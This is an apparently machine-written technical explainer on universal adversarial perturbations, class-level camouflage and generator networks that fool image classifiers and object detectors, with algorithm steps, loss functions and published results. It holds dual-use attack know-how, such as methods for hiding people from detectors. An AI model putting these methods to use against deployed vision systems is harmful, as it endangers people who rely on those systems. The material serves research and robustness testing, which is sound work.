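# Adversarial patterns shared by a whole class of objects, and the generative attacks that produce them

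## What a shared adversarial pattern is and how it differs from noise made for one image

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In computer vision, the input is a picture, and the alteration is usually a perturbation, a grid of small numbers that the attacker adds to the colour values of each pixel. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) traces the first algorithm for finding such perturbations in deep neural networks to 2013. That algorithm and many of its successors produce per-image noise, which means the attacker computes a new perturbation for each picture and uses it on that picture only.

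An attacker computes a shared adversarial pattern once, on a sample of pictures, and then applies it unchanged to other pictures. Some shared patterns are faint noise that a program can add to any image file; researchers call these universal, or image-agnostic, perturbations. Others are visible designs that people wear or paint on objects of one category, such as cars. Such a design is a class-level camouflage. An attacker can also train a generator, a neural network that outputs a perturbation in one pass, and reuse the network instead of a fixed pattern.

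### Outputs, access and budget

An image classifier takes a whole picture and outputs a score for each category on a fixed list. The category with the highest score is the predicted label. ImageNet, the photo collection used for most results on universal perturbations, has 1,000 categories. An untargeted attack succeeds when it changes the predicted label to any other label. A targeted attack is harder because it succeeds only when the model outputs the label the attacker chose.

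An object detector outputs a box, a category label and a confidence score for each object it finds. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019) attacked the detector Faster R-CNN in *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*. In its first stage, a region proposal network lists candidate boxes and scores how likely each is to contain an object. A filter removes boxes that overlap a better-scored one, and the second stage labels the top candidates and corrects their edges. The user sets a confidence threshold, and a box that scores below it does not count as a detection. An attacker can therefore hide a person by pushing scores below the threshold, without causing any wrong label. Huang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 instead of the default 0.8, which is a stricter test of a hiding attack because a person whose box still scores 0.6 counts as detected.

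A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients, which measure how fast a score changes as each pixel value changes, while a black-box attacker doesn't know the architecture or weights. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Bai and Huang, 2026) splits black-box attacks into two kinds. Query-based attacks send altered images to the model and estimate gradients from its outputs. Transfer-based attacks use the gradients of a substitute, called the surrogate model, to make a perturbation that may also work on the real one. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also separates white-box from black-box attacks and covers transfer under its own heading.

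The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make. Most papers measure it in the L-infinity norm, the largest change to any single colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255. A budget of 10, about 4% of the scale, is common for universal perturbations. People can often just see a distortion of 4%, according to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), although papers often call such noise imperceptible. Some papers instead use the L2 norm, the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, which gives quite different numbers because it adds up changes over the whole picture.

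### One objective for one image, another for a set

Let f be the model, x a picture, y the label that f gives to the unaltered picture, and L a loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from y. A white-box attacker who makes untargeted noise for one picture solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and, after each, brings the perturbation back within ε if it has gone over. DeepFool looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, instead of working within a fixed limit.

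For a shared perturbation the attacker takes n pictures and maximises the average loss over them, with one δ for all:

maximise (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces yᵢ with the chosen label and minimises the loss. The only formal difference from the per-image problem is that δ has no index i. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Universal Adversarial Training* that a universal attack is therefore a per-image attack with an extra constraint. On any given image, the best per-image noise does at least as well as a shared perturbation for the same model and budget.

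A small calculation shows what causes the loss of strength. Suppose two pictures, A and B, have three pixel values each, and the score of the correct label changes linearly near each picture. The gradient of the score is (1, 2, −1) for A and (2, −1, −1) for B. The attacker wants to lower both scores and may change each value by at most 0.1.

Noise made for A is (−0.1, −0.1, +0.1), which moves each value against the sign of A's gradient and lowers A's score by 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4. Noise made for B is (−0.1, +0.1, +0.1) and lowers B's score by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4. The two gradients have the same sign on the first and third values but opposite signs on the second, so the attacker has to choose a direction there. The summed gradient is (3, 1, −2), and the best shared noise moves each value against its sign, which gives (−0.1, −0.1, +0.1). This lowers A's score by 0.4 and B's by 0.2 − 0.1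 + 0.1 = 0.2. The total fall is 0.6, compared with 0.8 for separate noise, and the whole difference is in B's score.

If a label changes once its score has fallen by 0.25, the two separate perturbations fool the model on both pictures, but the shared one with the largest total effect fools it only on A. A different shared perturbation, (−0.1, −0.03, +0.1), lowers the scores by 0.26 and 0.27, which changes both labels even though its total of 0.53 is smaller. The perturbation with the highest average effect therefore may not have the highest fooling rate, which is the share of pictures whose predicted label changes.

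Shafahi and colleagues encountered a severe form of this problem. The usual training loss has no upper limit, so one badly misclassified picture can raise the average indefinitely while the others keep their labels. To prevent this, they capped each picture's loss at a fixed value, beyond which making the misclassification worse no longer raises the average. In the example, capping each fall at 0.25 gives the second perturbation 0.50 and the first only 0.45, so the second correctly ranks higher.

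An attacker can also make up for lost strength with a larger budget. If the labels in the example changed only after a fall of 0.3, separate noise would need a budget of 0.075 per value and shared noise 0.1125. The gap is wider on ImageNet, where Shafahi and colleagues give 10 as the usual budget for universal perturbations, while per-image noise with a budget of 2 is often enough to degrade an ordinarily trained classifier badly. A fooling rate for shared noise at 10 is therefore of little use in predicting how the same model performs at 2.

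### The universal perturbation of 2017

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that one faint perturbation can change a classifier's label on most natural images. Later papers date the work to 2017, the year of its conference version. A perturbation v is universal, by their definition, if it meets two conditions:

- its norm is at most ε;
- for a picture drawn at random from the distribution of natural images, the label of x + v differs from the label of x with probability at least 1 − τ.

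The attacker chooses both ε and τ, so calling a perturbation "universal" doesn't imply any particular success rate. The notation also varies between papers. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues write ξ for the budget and δ for the tolerated failure rate, while Shafahi and colleagues use ξ for the failure rate and δ for the perturbation.

The algorithm does not maximise an average loss. It builds v up from small corrections, one picture at a time:

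1. Choose a set X of pictures and start with v = 0.
2. Take the next picture x. If x + v already has a different label from x, leave v as it is and go on.
3. Otherwise use DeepFool to find the smallest extra perturbation, in the L2 norm, that carries x + v over the decision boundary, the surface in the space of pictures where the predicted label changes.
4. Add the extra perturbation to v and project the sum back inside the budget. With an L-infinity budget of 10, this means cutting every value above 10 to 10 and every value below −10 to −10.
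5. At the end of the set, measure the fooling rate on X. Stop if it has reached 1 − τ, and otherwise go through X again.

A correction for one picture can return an earlier picture to its original label, and the projection can cancel part of a correction, so the algorithm makes several passes. Shafahi and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees it will converge. It aims for a universal perturbation within the budget, not the smallest one, and many such perturbations exist. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtained different perturbations for the same network by changing the order of the pictures. These had a similar general pattern, but their individual values hardly matched (their normalised inner products were at most 0.1, where identical perturbations would give 1).

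They computed v from 10,000 ImageNet training pictures, ten per category, and tested it on the 50,000 validation pictures, which the algorithm had not used. With a budget of 10, the fooling rate across six networks ranged from 77.8% on VGG-19 to 93.7% on VGG-F. The rates on the training pictures were within two percentage points of these, so the perturbation did not work only on the pictures used to compute it. Even a perturbation computed from 500 pictures, one for every two categories, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set.

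With an L2 norm of 2,000, the universal perturbation fooled the network CaffeNet on 85% of the validation pictures, while random vectors of the same size fooled it on 10%. The paper attributes the difference to the geometry of the decision boundary. The shortest paths to the boundary, computed for many pictures, point in directions that lie mostly in a space of few dimensions. In the terms of the small example, the gradients of different pictures agree in sign far more often than they would by chance. A random vector from the span of the 100 main directions fooled the network on nearly 38% of new pictures. This supports the explanation, but more than half of the 85% still depends on the algorithm's choice of one particular direction within that space.

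The method is slow because it treats one picture at a time and calls DeepFool for each. Shafahi and colleagues computed the gradient of the average loss on small batches and updated the perturbation after each batch, which was 13 times faster. Most later work does the same. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also varies the model's weights and the training pictures slightly during the optimisation, so that the perturbation has to work against many slightly different models. With white-box access and the same budget of 10, it reports an average fooling rate of 95.9% over five networks, against 82.5% for the original algorithm.

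All five are convolutional networks from before 2017, so the gain is not evidence about the vision transformers that have since come into wide use. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) cites several recent studies in which universal perturbations designed for convolutional networks showed limitations on transformers. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, 2026) used an evolutionary search that needs no gradients. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 30.9% on the convolutional network ResNet-50 and from 81.1% to 58.2% on the transformer ViT-B/16. The transformer lost about half as many percentage points but was still vulnerable. These figures can't be compared with fooling rates at an L-infinity budget of 10, because the paper limits the size of the noise in a different way.

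### Four scopes

Zhang, Bai and Huang sort perturbations by scope into those for one sample, for one class and for all data. A narrower scope lets the attacker exploit more features specific to the sample or class, but less of the work carries over to other data. Generators need a separate category because the attacker reuses the network, not necessarily the noise.

| Scope of the claim | What the attacker computes in advance | Work for each new picture |
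|---|---|---|
| One image | Nothing | A full optimisation |
| One category | One perturbation or visible pattern | None beyond applying it |
| All images | One perturbation | None beyond adding it |
| One generator for all images | The weights of a network | One pass through the network, if its output depends on the picture |

A perturbation computed from pictures of certain categories can also affect other categories. In *CD-UAP*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) tested a perturbation aimed at five of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures. Accuracy fell by 63.2 percentage points on those five and by 53.7 on the other 95.

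A class-discriminative universal perturbation is trained with two losses to confine the damage to chosen categories. One loss pushes pictures of those categories away from their correct labels, and the other holds all other pictures to theirs. Half of every training batch comes from each group, since otherwise the 95 other categories would dominate the chosen five. With both losses, accuracy fell by 48.8 points on the chosen five and 17.3 points on the rest. The attack on the five lost some force, but the damage elsewhere shrank by two thirds. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 15, the results depended heavily on the categories. Accuracy on ResNet-152 fell by 78.7 points for three kinds of aircraft and 16.1 for everything else. On VGG-16, it fell by 20.0 points for three kinds of space object and 18.5 for everything else, so the attack was barely selective. The selectivity is meant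 to make the attack harder to notice, because a classifier that fails on everything soon draws attention.

*Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021) uses a looser definition, in which a class-wise perturbation is computed to fool the model on one category, regardless of its effect on others, though it still affects them strongly. The paper uses these perturbations to harden models but rejects them as a method of attack, arguing that an attacker does not know the category of an incoming image and so cannot choose the right perturbation. That objection applies to someone tampering with a stream of image files, but not to someone painting a car, who already knows the object's category.

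### Two meanings of "instance-agnostic"

Huang and colleagues introduced the term "instance-agnostic" as the physical counterpart of "image-agnostic". An image-agnostic attack adds one global pattern to different digital images. An instance-agnostic attack uses one camouflage pattern on all objects of a category, in varied physical scenes. An instance is a particular object, such as one person or one car, and they claim that the pattern does not have to be remade for each one.

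Feng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Generative Targeted Attacks with Pattern Injection*, use "instance" differently, to mean an input picture. An instance-specific attack optimises noise for one picture through repeated gradient steps. An instance-agnostic attack learns either a universal perturbation or a generator from a whole dataset. The generator may well output different noise for every picture, so "instance-agnostic" describes how the attack was learned, not whether its noise stays the same.

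The two usages of "instance-agnostic" differ on whether the term covers a generator whose output varies with the input. Feng and colleagues apply it to such a generator. Nobody could print one of its outputs on a shirt and expect the attack to carry over, because the network would have produced different noise for the next camera frame. Feng and colleagues also apply the term to a universal perturbation for ImageNet pictures, even if no one has tried it on an object. Readers can tell which usage an abstract follows by checking whether the test kept a pattern fixed or only the weights of a network.

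### What sharing buys

Per-image noise is stronger, but one reason to use a universal perturbation instead is that it saves computation. Once the perturbation exists, attacking a new image only requires adding it, without computing gradients or accessing any model again. Shafahi and colleagues mention attackers who cannot compute noise on the spot and attackers who will choose their object only later, in the field. The saved computation also determines which tests over large datasets are feasible.

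The other reason for sharing a pattern is that an attacker cannot make a new one for each picture of a physical object. A camera filming a walking person records many pictures a second, each from a slightly different distance and angle and in slightly different light, while the print on the person's jacket stays the same. The attacker also cannot control the background, whereas per-image noise normally covers the whole picture. Any pattern on an object is therefore shared across at least the views of that object. A claim that it also works on other objects in the category needs separate evidence.

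A high fooling rate for universal noise on image files does not establish either claim, because the program that adds the noise aligns it with the image pixel by pixel, at full size. A pattern on cloth, however, fills part of the frame, folds, and reaches the model through a camera lens.

### What a tester settles first

A published success rate means little until four things about it are known: the scope, the access, the budget and the score.

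To judge a pattern's scope, the tester needs to know which pictures or objects the attacker used to make it, and whether the test used others. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues kept the two sets separate. The equivalent for a garment is a test on people whose pictures were not in the training set. A claim that a pattern affects only certain categories also needs a figure for how much it affects the others.

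In a white-box attack, the attacker can use the target model's own gradients. A white-box result therefore describes the case most favourable to the attacker, and it can serve as a warning about a model whose weights are public. When a model is available only through an interface, the attack relies on gradients from a surrogate model or on queries to the target, so a tester needs to know which surrogate the attack used or how many queries it made.

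A perturbation budget is complete only when it includes the norm and the pixel scale. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' paper uses both an L-infinity budget of 10 and an L2 budget of 2,000. The L-infinity budget is for pixel values from 0 to 255, and it becomes 0.039 when they run from 0 to 1. For a visible pattern, a per-pixel limit may not apply, and the important limits are the area it covers, its position on the object and the appearance it has to keep.

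Papers differ most in how they score success. The fooling rate is the share of pictures whose label changes under the attack, whether or not the original label was right. The fall in accuracy counts labels that went from right to wrong, minus those that went from wrong to right, so it can never exceed the fooling rate on the same pictures. A targeted attack calls for the target accuracy, the share of perturbed pictures that receive the chosen label, and the tester should leave out pictures that already had that label. A detector's result depends on the confidence threshold and on how closely a box must fit to count as a detection. Some models output no label, such as the driving models that *UniAda* (2026) attacks, which output a steering angle and an acceleration. An attack on these models normally counts as successful when the output shifts by more than a preset amount. In one of the paper's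 examples the steering angle goes from 0.1° to 21°, which would pass almost any threshold, but for smaller shifts the success rate depends on the threshold chosen.

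## Training a network to produce the perturbation

The 2017 algorithm builds a universal perturbation from corrections for one picture after another. An attacker can instead use ordinary neural-network training to create a generator that produces the perturbation. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (Hayes and Danezis, 2017) reports that three groups published this idea within four days of one another. Of the three papers, *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) covers the widest range of cases, with shared and picture-dependent noise, targeted and untargeted attacks, and two kinds of vision model. Later papers call its method GAP and often use it as a baseline.

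The design comes from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to output realistic pictures while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. GAP keeps the generator but replaces the discriminator with the classifier under attack, whose weights stay frozen. The generator's output has to fool the classifier but doesn't have to look like anything in particular. Poursaeed and colleagues also tried adding the usual discriminator loss, but the results were worse.

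### How GAP trains a shared pattern

1. The attacker draws a picture-sized grid Z of random numbers between 0 and 1, once, and keeps it for the whole of training.
2. The generator f turns Z into another grid of the same size, f(Z).
3. A rescaling step multiplies the whole grid by min(1, ε / ‖f(Z)‖), which brings it within the budget ε. The result is the perturbation.
4. The attacker adds the perturbation to a batch of training pictures and clips any pixel value that has left the valid range.
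5. The frozen classifier outputs probabilities for the altered pictures, and a fooling loss turns these into one number.
6. The attacker computes the gradient of that number with respect to the generator's weights, going back through the classifier, and updates only the generator.

Suppose the largest value in f(Z) is 25 and the L-infinity budget is 10. The factor is then 10/25 = 0.4, and values of 25, −15 and 5 become 10, −6 and 2. Clipping each value separately would give 10, −10 and 5. Rescaling preserves the proportions of the pattern, but a single extreme value weakens all the others. If one value were 250 and the rest at most 25, the factor would be 0.04 and the rest would shrink to 1 or less. The factor never exceeds 1, so a generator whose largest output is 4 uses only 4 of the 10 allowed. The clipping in step 4 can also remove part of the perturbation, since a pixel at 250 can rise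 by only 5 before it reaches the maximum of 255.

Because the input never changes, the trained network always outputs the same pattern, so the attacker can save the pattern and discard the network. The pattern is a universal perturbation of the same kind as the 2017 one, but it is found by adjusting the weights of a network instead of the pixel values. A plausible reason this helps is that a convolutional generator applies the same filters at every position, which steers the search towards regular textures.

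### The three losses

All three losses start from the cross-entropy H, which for a single correct answer is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to it. Write k for the classifier's probabilities on the altered picture, y for the picture's correct label, m for the label that the classifier finds least likely for the unaltered picture, and t for a label chosen by the attacker. Training minimises one of these:

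- untargeted: −log H(k, y), which falls as the correct label loses probability;
- untargeted, by way of the least likely label: log H(k, m), which falls as that label gains probability;
- targeted: log H(k, t), which falls as the chosen label gains probability.

Poursaeed and colleagues found the two untargeted losses about equally good. For the network Inception-v3, a loss computed on the raw scores worked best.

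The outer logarithm matters for a shared pattern because it shifts the generator's reward towards pictures whose labels have not yet changed. When the probability of the correct label falls from 0.9 to 0.1, plain cross-entropy rises by 2.2. When it falls from 0.1 to 0.001, cross-entropy rises by another 4.6, although the label has almost certainly changed already. Plain cross-entropy therefore rewards the generator most for pictures that need no further change. With the outer logarithm applied to each picture separately, as in the formulas, the loss rises by 3.1 for the first drop and only 1.1 for the second. Shafahi and colleagues' cap on each picture's loss is a cruder way to deal with the same problem.

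Hayes and Danezis also cap the size of the perturbation. Their loss compares the log-probability of the correct label with that of the most likely incorrect label, and ignores a picture once the incorrect label is more probable. Unlike GAP's loss, theirs also penalizes the size of the perturbation. They start training at a tenth of the permitted size and increase it whenever the loss stops improving.

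### Results for the shared pattern

With an L-infinity budget of 10, GAP's shared pattern fooled VGG-16 on 83.7% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, compared with 78.8% for the 2017 algorithm. On VGG-19, the rates were 80.1% and 77.8%. The paper also reports 82.7% against 78.9% for "Inception", but the first figure is for GAP on Inception-v3 and the second is for the older algorithm on GoogLeNet, an earlier network, so they are not evidence of an improvement.

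Targeted shared patterns are harder to make, and Poursaeed and colleagues describe theirs as the first effective ones. They trained a separate generator for each of ten randomly chosen classes to attack Inception-v3. At budget 10, the average target accuracy, or share of pictures given the chosen label, was 52.0%. A pattern aimed at "soccer ball" reached 74.1%.

With an L2 budget of 2,000, GAP beat the 2017 algorithm on VGG-16 (93.9% against 90.3%) and VGG-19 (94.9% against 84.5%) but did worse on ResNet-152 (79.5% against 88.5%). The L2 experiments used a different generator architecture, U-Net, which did worse than the alternative in most of the paper's tests. This may partly explain the ResNet-152 result.

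Hayes and Danezis's generator did not have this trouble with ResNet-152. With the same L2 budget, it produced an error rate of 91.4%, compared with 90.1% for their own run of the 2017 algorithm. On VGG-19 their generator did worse than the algorithm, 86.0% to 88.6%, although GAP had done better there by ten points. Because the order changes from one implementation to the next, a lead of a few points for either approach is weak evidence about generators in general.

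Hayes and Danezis count every wrong label on the altered pictures as an error, although their VGG-19 mislabelled 29% of pictures before the attack. They set their 84.6% error rate for L-infinity noise beside GAP's 80.1%, which is a fooling rate, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Their comparison with their own run of the 2017 algorithm is sounder because it uses the same measure for both methods. There, the generator leads by 0.2 to 3.3 points on ImageNet and by 7 to 9 points on the small pictures of CIFAR-10.

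The victims in all these experiments, and in those described below, are again convolutional networks, not vision transformers.

### Giving the generator the picture

In a second version of GAP, the generator receives the picture to be attacked instead of the fixed random grid. The rescaling, the frozen classifier and the losses stay the same. After training, the attacker can produce separate noise for each picture with one pass through the generator, without needing the classifier or any gradients.

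Speed is the main attraction of these generators. Poursaeed and colleagues report an average of 0.28 milliseconds per picture for Inception-v3 on a graphics card of the time, compared with an optimisation method that could take minutes. That figure is hard to reconcile with another in the same paper, where a generator of the same type needs 336 milliseconds for a street scene of 1,024 by 512 pixels. This is 1,200 times as long for six to ten times as many pixels. *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2021) reports 10 to 15 milliseconds for comparable generators and 0.13 to 5.6 seconds for methods that optimise noise for each picture. Generators are much faster by any of these measurements, but 0.28 milliseconds is a poor basis for planning a test.

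Poursaeed and colleagues' results at an L-infinity budget of 10 allow a direct comparison of the two versions:

| Victim and goal | One shared pattern | Noise made from each picture |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, any other label | 83.7% | 80.8% |
| VGG-19, any other label | 80.1% | 84.1% |
| Inception-v3, any other label | 82.7% | 98.3% |
| Inception-v3, chosen label (mean of ten classes) | 52.0% | 89.1% |
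| FCN-8s, chosen label for every pixel | 92.1% | 96.3% |

The attacker wanted FCN-8s, a segmentation model that labels each pixel of a street scene, to output the same chosen map for every scene. At a noise budget of 5, noise generated from each picture beat a single pattern used on all pictures by 7.5 points (87.0% against 79.5%). At a budget of 20 the lead was only 1.0 point, so the generator gained less from seeing the scene when the attacker could add more noise.

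The VGG-16 row is odd because a generator that receives the picture could learn to ignore it and output one pattern for everything, so it should be able to do about as well as the shared version. A convolutional generator that ignored its input would be largely confined to flat or repeating textures, but these can fool a classifier well. Poursaeed and colleagues remark that in the untargeted case their model "converges to simple patterns which can change the prediction for most images", though these patterns still contain some features of the input. The generator therefore made little use of the picture on VGG-16.

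Later work shows that this was a fault of the training. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) trained picture-dependent generators with the same general architecture that fooled VGG-16 on 99.6% to 99.8% of pictures at the same budget. At a budget of 7, they still fooled it on at least 95.3% of pictures, compared with 66.9% for GAP.

Their paper attributes the improvement to a new loss, but something else seems to have contributed. A generator trained on paintings against ResNet-152, using ordinary cross-entropy instead of the new loss, fooled VGG-16 79.2% of the time, although VGG-16 wasn't used in training. GAP did only slightly better, at 80.8%, with full access to VGG-16. The budget step may be part of the explanation, since the 2019 generator clips each value separately and so avoids the weakening that a single extreme value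 causes in GAP.

Conditioning also matters less for targeted attacks than the gap between 52.0% and 89.1% suggests. Yang and colleagues compared a picture-dependent generator with a fixed universal perturbation from earlier work, both aimed at the label "sea lion" with a budget of 10. Target accuracy was 83.5% for the generator and 82.9% for the fixed perturbation on VGG-16, 74.0% and 75.6% on VGG-19, and 80.5% and 70.2% on ResNet-152. The carefully optimised fixed pattern roughly matched the generator on two of the three networks. The comparison covers a single target class, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

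Yang and colleagues also stretched their generator's noise to the full range of pixel values and showed it to classifiers by itself. Three networks not used in training assigned the target class an average probability of 0.35 to 0.46, compared with less than 0.01 for noise from a per-image method. Much of the generator's output is therefore a pattern for the target class that would work on many pictures, with some adjustment to each one.

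For anyone assessing a printed pattern, only the middle column of the table applies.

### A generator for many patterns

GAP's shared version yields one pattern per training run. In *NAG*, Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017) wanted a generator that outputs a different universal perturbation for every random input, so that one training run produces a whole family. Researchers can learn more about a classifier's weaknesses from a family than from a single example, and defenders who train models on adversarial pictures need a large and varied supply.

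NAG takes ten random numbers as input, drawn afresh each time. Its last layer applies tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and multiplies the result by 10, so every value stays within the budget. The fooling loss is −log(1 − q), where q is the probability that the classifier assigns, on the altered picture, to the label it gave the clean one, so the loss doesn't require correct labels.

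With this loss alone, the generator could map all inputs to the same effective pattern. A diversity loss is meant to prevent that. For example, given a batch of 32 pictures, the generator outputs 32 perturbations and adds one to each picture. It then shuffles the perturbations, so that each picture also appears with a perturbation meant for another. The diversity loss rewards the generator when the classifier's output probabilities differ between the two versions of the same picture, since only the perturbations can account for the difference.

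The two aims compete. Mopuri and colleagues measured variety by counting how many labels it takes to cover 95% of the classifier's outputs on perturbed pictures. For ResNet-50:

| Weight of the diversity loss | Fooling rate | Labels covering 95% of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.0% | 253 |
| 1 | 86.6% | 315 |
| 10 | 76.3% | 348 |

They used a weight of 1 for their main results, which gives up 2.4 points of fooling rate for 62 more labels.

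The count is an indirect measure, because a single perturbation can lead a network to assign many different labels across a set of pictures. On the network VGG-F, the 2017 algorithm's perturbation produces 173 labels, against 257 for NAG. The NAG figure comes from the averaged results of ten perturbations, and pooling ten may by itself account for some of the increase.

NAG's average fooling rate over 100 random inputs was higher than the 2017 algorithm's on five of the six networks with figures for both. The largest gain was on GoogLeNet, at 90.4% against 78.9%. On VGG-16, NAG was slightly lower, at 77.6% against 78.3%. The standard deviation between perturbations was 1.5 to 2.8 points, so nearly any random input gives a usable pattern. When Mopuri and colleagues moved in small steps from one random input to another, the pattern changed gradually and the fooling rate stayed high throughout.

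They also argue that repeated runs of the 2017 algorithm give patterns that look nearly the same. This can be true even though Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured low inner products between such patterns. For example, if a pattern of regular stripes is shifted by a quarter of the stripes' spacing, it looks much the same, but its inner product with the original is zero.

Hayes and Danezis produced varied patterns without a diversity loss. Their generator receives 100 random numbers, and they trained one copy on a fixed input and one on changing inputs. The two copies were almost equally effective, with error rates on three CIFAR-10 networks differing by at most one percentage point. It is less clear how much the patterns varied. Hayes and Danezis report that patterns from different inputs were structurally very similar, even as the differences between their individual pixel values grew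 during training.

To test the perturbations as a defence, they retrained a VGG-19 model on those from one generator. The model then classified nearly all pictures carrying them correctly, but a new generator trained against it produced perturbations that fooled it. After 20 rounds of retraining and attack, the success of a fresh attack had fallen by only 25%. One generator's output, however varied, evidently leaves out many of the perturbations that would fool the model.

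### A loss that works with other people's pictures

GAP and NAG are both trained on ImageNet pictures, but an attacker may have no pictures of the kind the victim model was trained on. Naseer, Khan and colleagues trained their 2019 generators on paintings, comics or chest X-rays instead. Their relativistic loss uses the difference between the classifier's scores on the altered picture, a′, and on the clean picture, a, rather than a′ alone. Training maximises the cross-entropy of a′ − a with respect to y, the classifier's own label for the clean picture.

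Suppose a three-class classifier gives a clean picture the scores 8, 2 and 1, which makes it 99.7% sure of the first class. At the start of training the noise does almost nothing, so the altered picture gets the same scores. The slope of ordinary cross-entropy with respect to the first score is the probability minus one, or −0.003, which gives the generator next to no guidance. If cross-entropy is instead applied to the differences a′ − a, which are all zero, each class has a probability of one third and the slope is −0.67, about 200 times as steep. Once the noise has changed the scores to 5, 4 and 1, the slope is −0.28 for ordinary cross-entropy and −0.99 for the version that uses differences.

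The paper attributes the benefit to these larger gradients. Their overall size can hardly be the whole reason, because the paper trains with Adam, which largely cancels out any factor common to all gradients. The balance between pictures may explain the benefit better. Under ordinary cross-entropy, pictures that the classifier is sure about contribute almost nothing to the average gradient at first, whereas under the relativistic loss they contribute from the start.

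The choice of training pictures made little difference when the attacker had the victim's weights. At a budget of 10, the generators trained on paintings, comics and ImageNet fooled VGG-16 on 99.6%, 99.8% and 99.8% of ImageNet pictures, and the results on VGG-19 and Inception-v3 were just as close. The attacker still needs a model to train against, but doesn't need that model's training data.

The paper also gives a targeted version of the loss, which is the sum of two terms. The first pulls the altered picture towards the chosen label, and the second holds the clean picture to its own label. As written, the second term has no effect on training, because it depends only on the clean picture and the frozen classifier, neither of which the generator can change.

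### From one target to any target

A targeted GAP generator is trained for a single target label, so an attacker who wants to be able to target any of ImageNet's 1,000 categories would have to train 1,000 generators. Later work has changed what the generator learns about a target and how the attacker specifies it.

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, kept one generator per target and changed the loss. GAP pushes the classifier to give the target label a probability of 1 and all others 0. Real pictures of the target do not produce that output. A photo of a fire truck might get 0.8 for "fire truck" and the rest spread over other vehicles. The 2021 loss therefore compares perturbed pictures with real pictures of the target class, and has three parts:

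- The first measures how far the classifier's output for a perturbed picture is from its output for a real target picture. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, taken in both directions.
- The second does the same for copies of the training pictures that the attacker has rotated, cropped, flipped or recoloured before perturbing them. This favours patterns that survive such changes.
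- The third looks at the batch as a whole. It computes how similar each perturbed picture is to each perturbed copy, and how similar the real target pictures are to one another, and pushes the first set of similarities towards the second.

None of this requires class labels, so the frozen network can be one trained on unlabelled pictures. The attacker does need pictures of the target, and the paper used 1,300 per class.

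When the attacker had the victim's weights, the new loss barely changed the results. At a budget of 16, target accuracy averaged over ten classes was 98.5% on VGG-19, 97.6% on DenseNet-121 and 97.0% on ResNet-50, and GAP was within 0.4 points on each. The new loss improves transfer to other models, an advantage that white-box results at this budget do not show.

Yang and colleagues reduced the number of generators by giving theirs two inputs, the picture and the target class. A small extra network turns the target class's number into a list of values, and the generator copies that list to every position of its internal map of the picture, so all later layers receive information about both the picture and the target. In training, each picture in a batch gets a random target, and the loss is the ordinary cross-entropy with that target. Like NAG, the generator uses tanh to keep the perturbation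 within the budget.

One such generator covered eight targets. With a perturbation budget of 16, its white-box target accuracy was 93.4% on Inception-v3 and 93.2% on ResNet-152. Eight separate generators of an earlier design reached 94.2% and 96.6%. The shared generator was 0.8 and 3.4 points less accurate, but it required one training run instead of eight.

The training required grows with the number of targets because one network has limited capacity. To cover all 1,000 classes, Yang and colleagues trained 20 generators with 50 targets each. They assigned similar classes to different generators because they had found that a generator trained on similar targets learned more slowly and gave weaker results. Similar targets could share features, but they are also harder for the generator to keep apart. Two similar breeds of dog, for instance, need patterns that differ only in detail.

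Feng and colleagues (2023) gave the generator more direct information about the target. Their pattern injection stores a prototype for the target class and feeds it into the generator's internal layers. They also combine a fixed set of filters learned from the whole dataset with a set computed for each picture, so the noise has a shared part and an individual part.

A generator that takes a class number as input can target only the classes that have been given a number. GAKer (2024) replaces the number with a picture of the target, so the attacker can choose a class that was absent from training. The generator mixes features extracted from that picture into its features of the picture under attack, and the loss pulls the result towards the target picture in feature space. CD-MTA (2025) extends this to victim models trained on other datasets, whose classes the attacker does not know, and needs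 one example picture of the target. For both methods, the important result is the success rate on unseen classes, reported separately from the rate on training classes. An average over the two would hide whether the generator had learned to use the example picture or had only memorised a pattern for each training class.

### How failure shows

A generator can train without any error message and still produce much weaker attacks than it should. A test that uses such a generator will overestimate how well the vision system resists attack.

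One fault is collapse, in which the generator gives nearly the same output for every input. This defeats the purpose of a generator like NAG. If a picture-dependent generator collapses, the attack is a universal perturbation, which changes the scope of the claim. The fooling rate does not reveal collapse, but a tester can check for it by adding the noise made for one picture to another. If the success rate hardly falls, the generator was making little use of the picture. Comparing the outputs directly also helps, provided the tester looks at both the pixel values and the visible structure, since the stripes example shows that either can mislead on its own.

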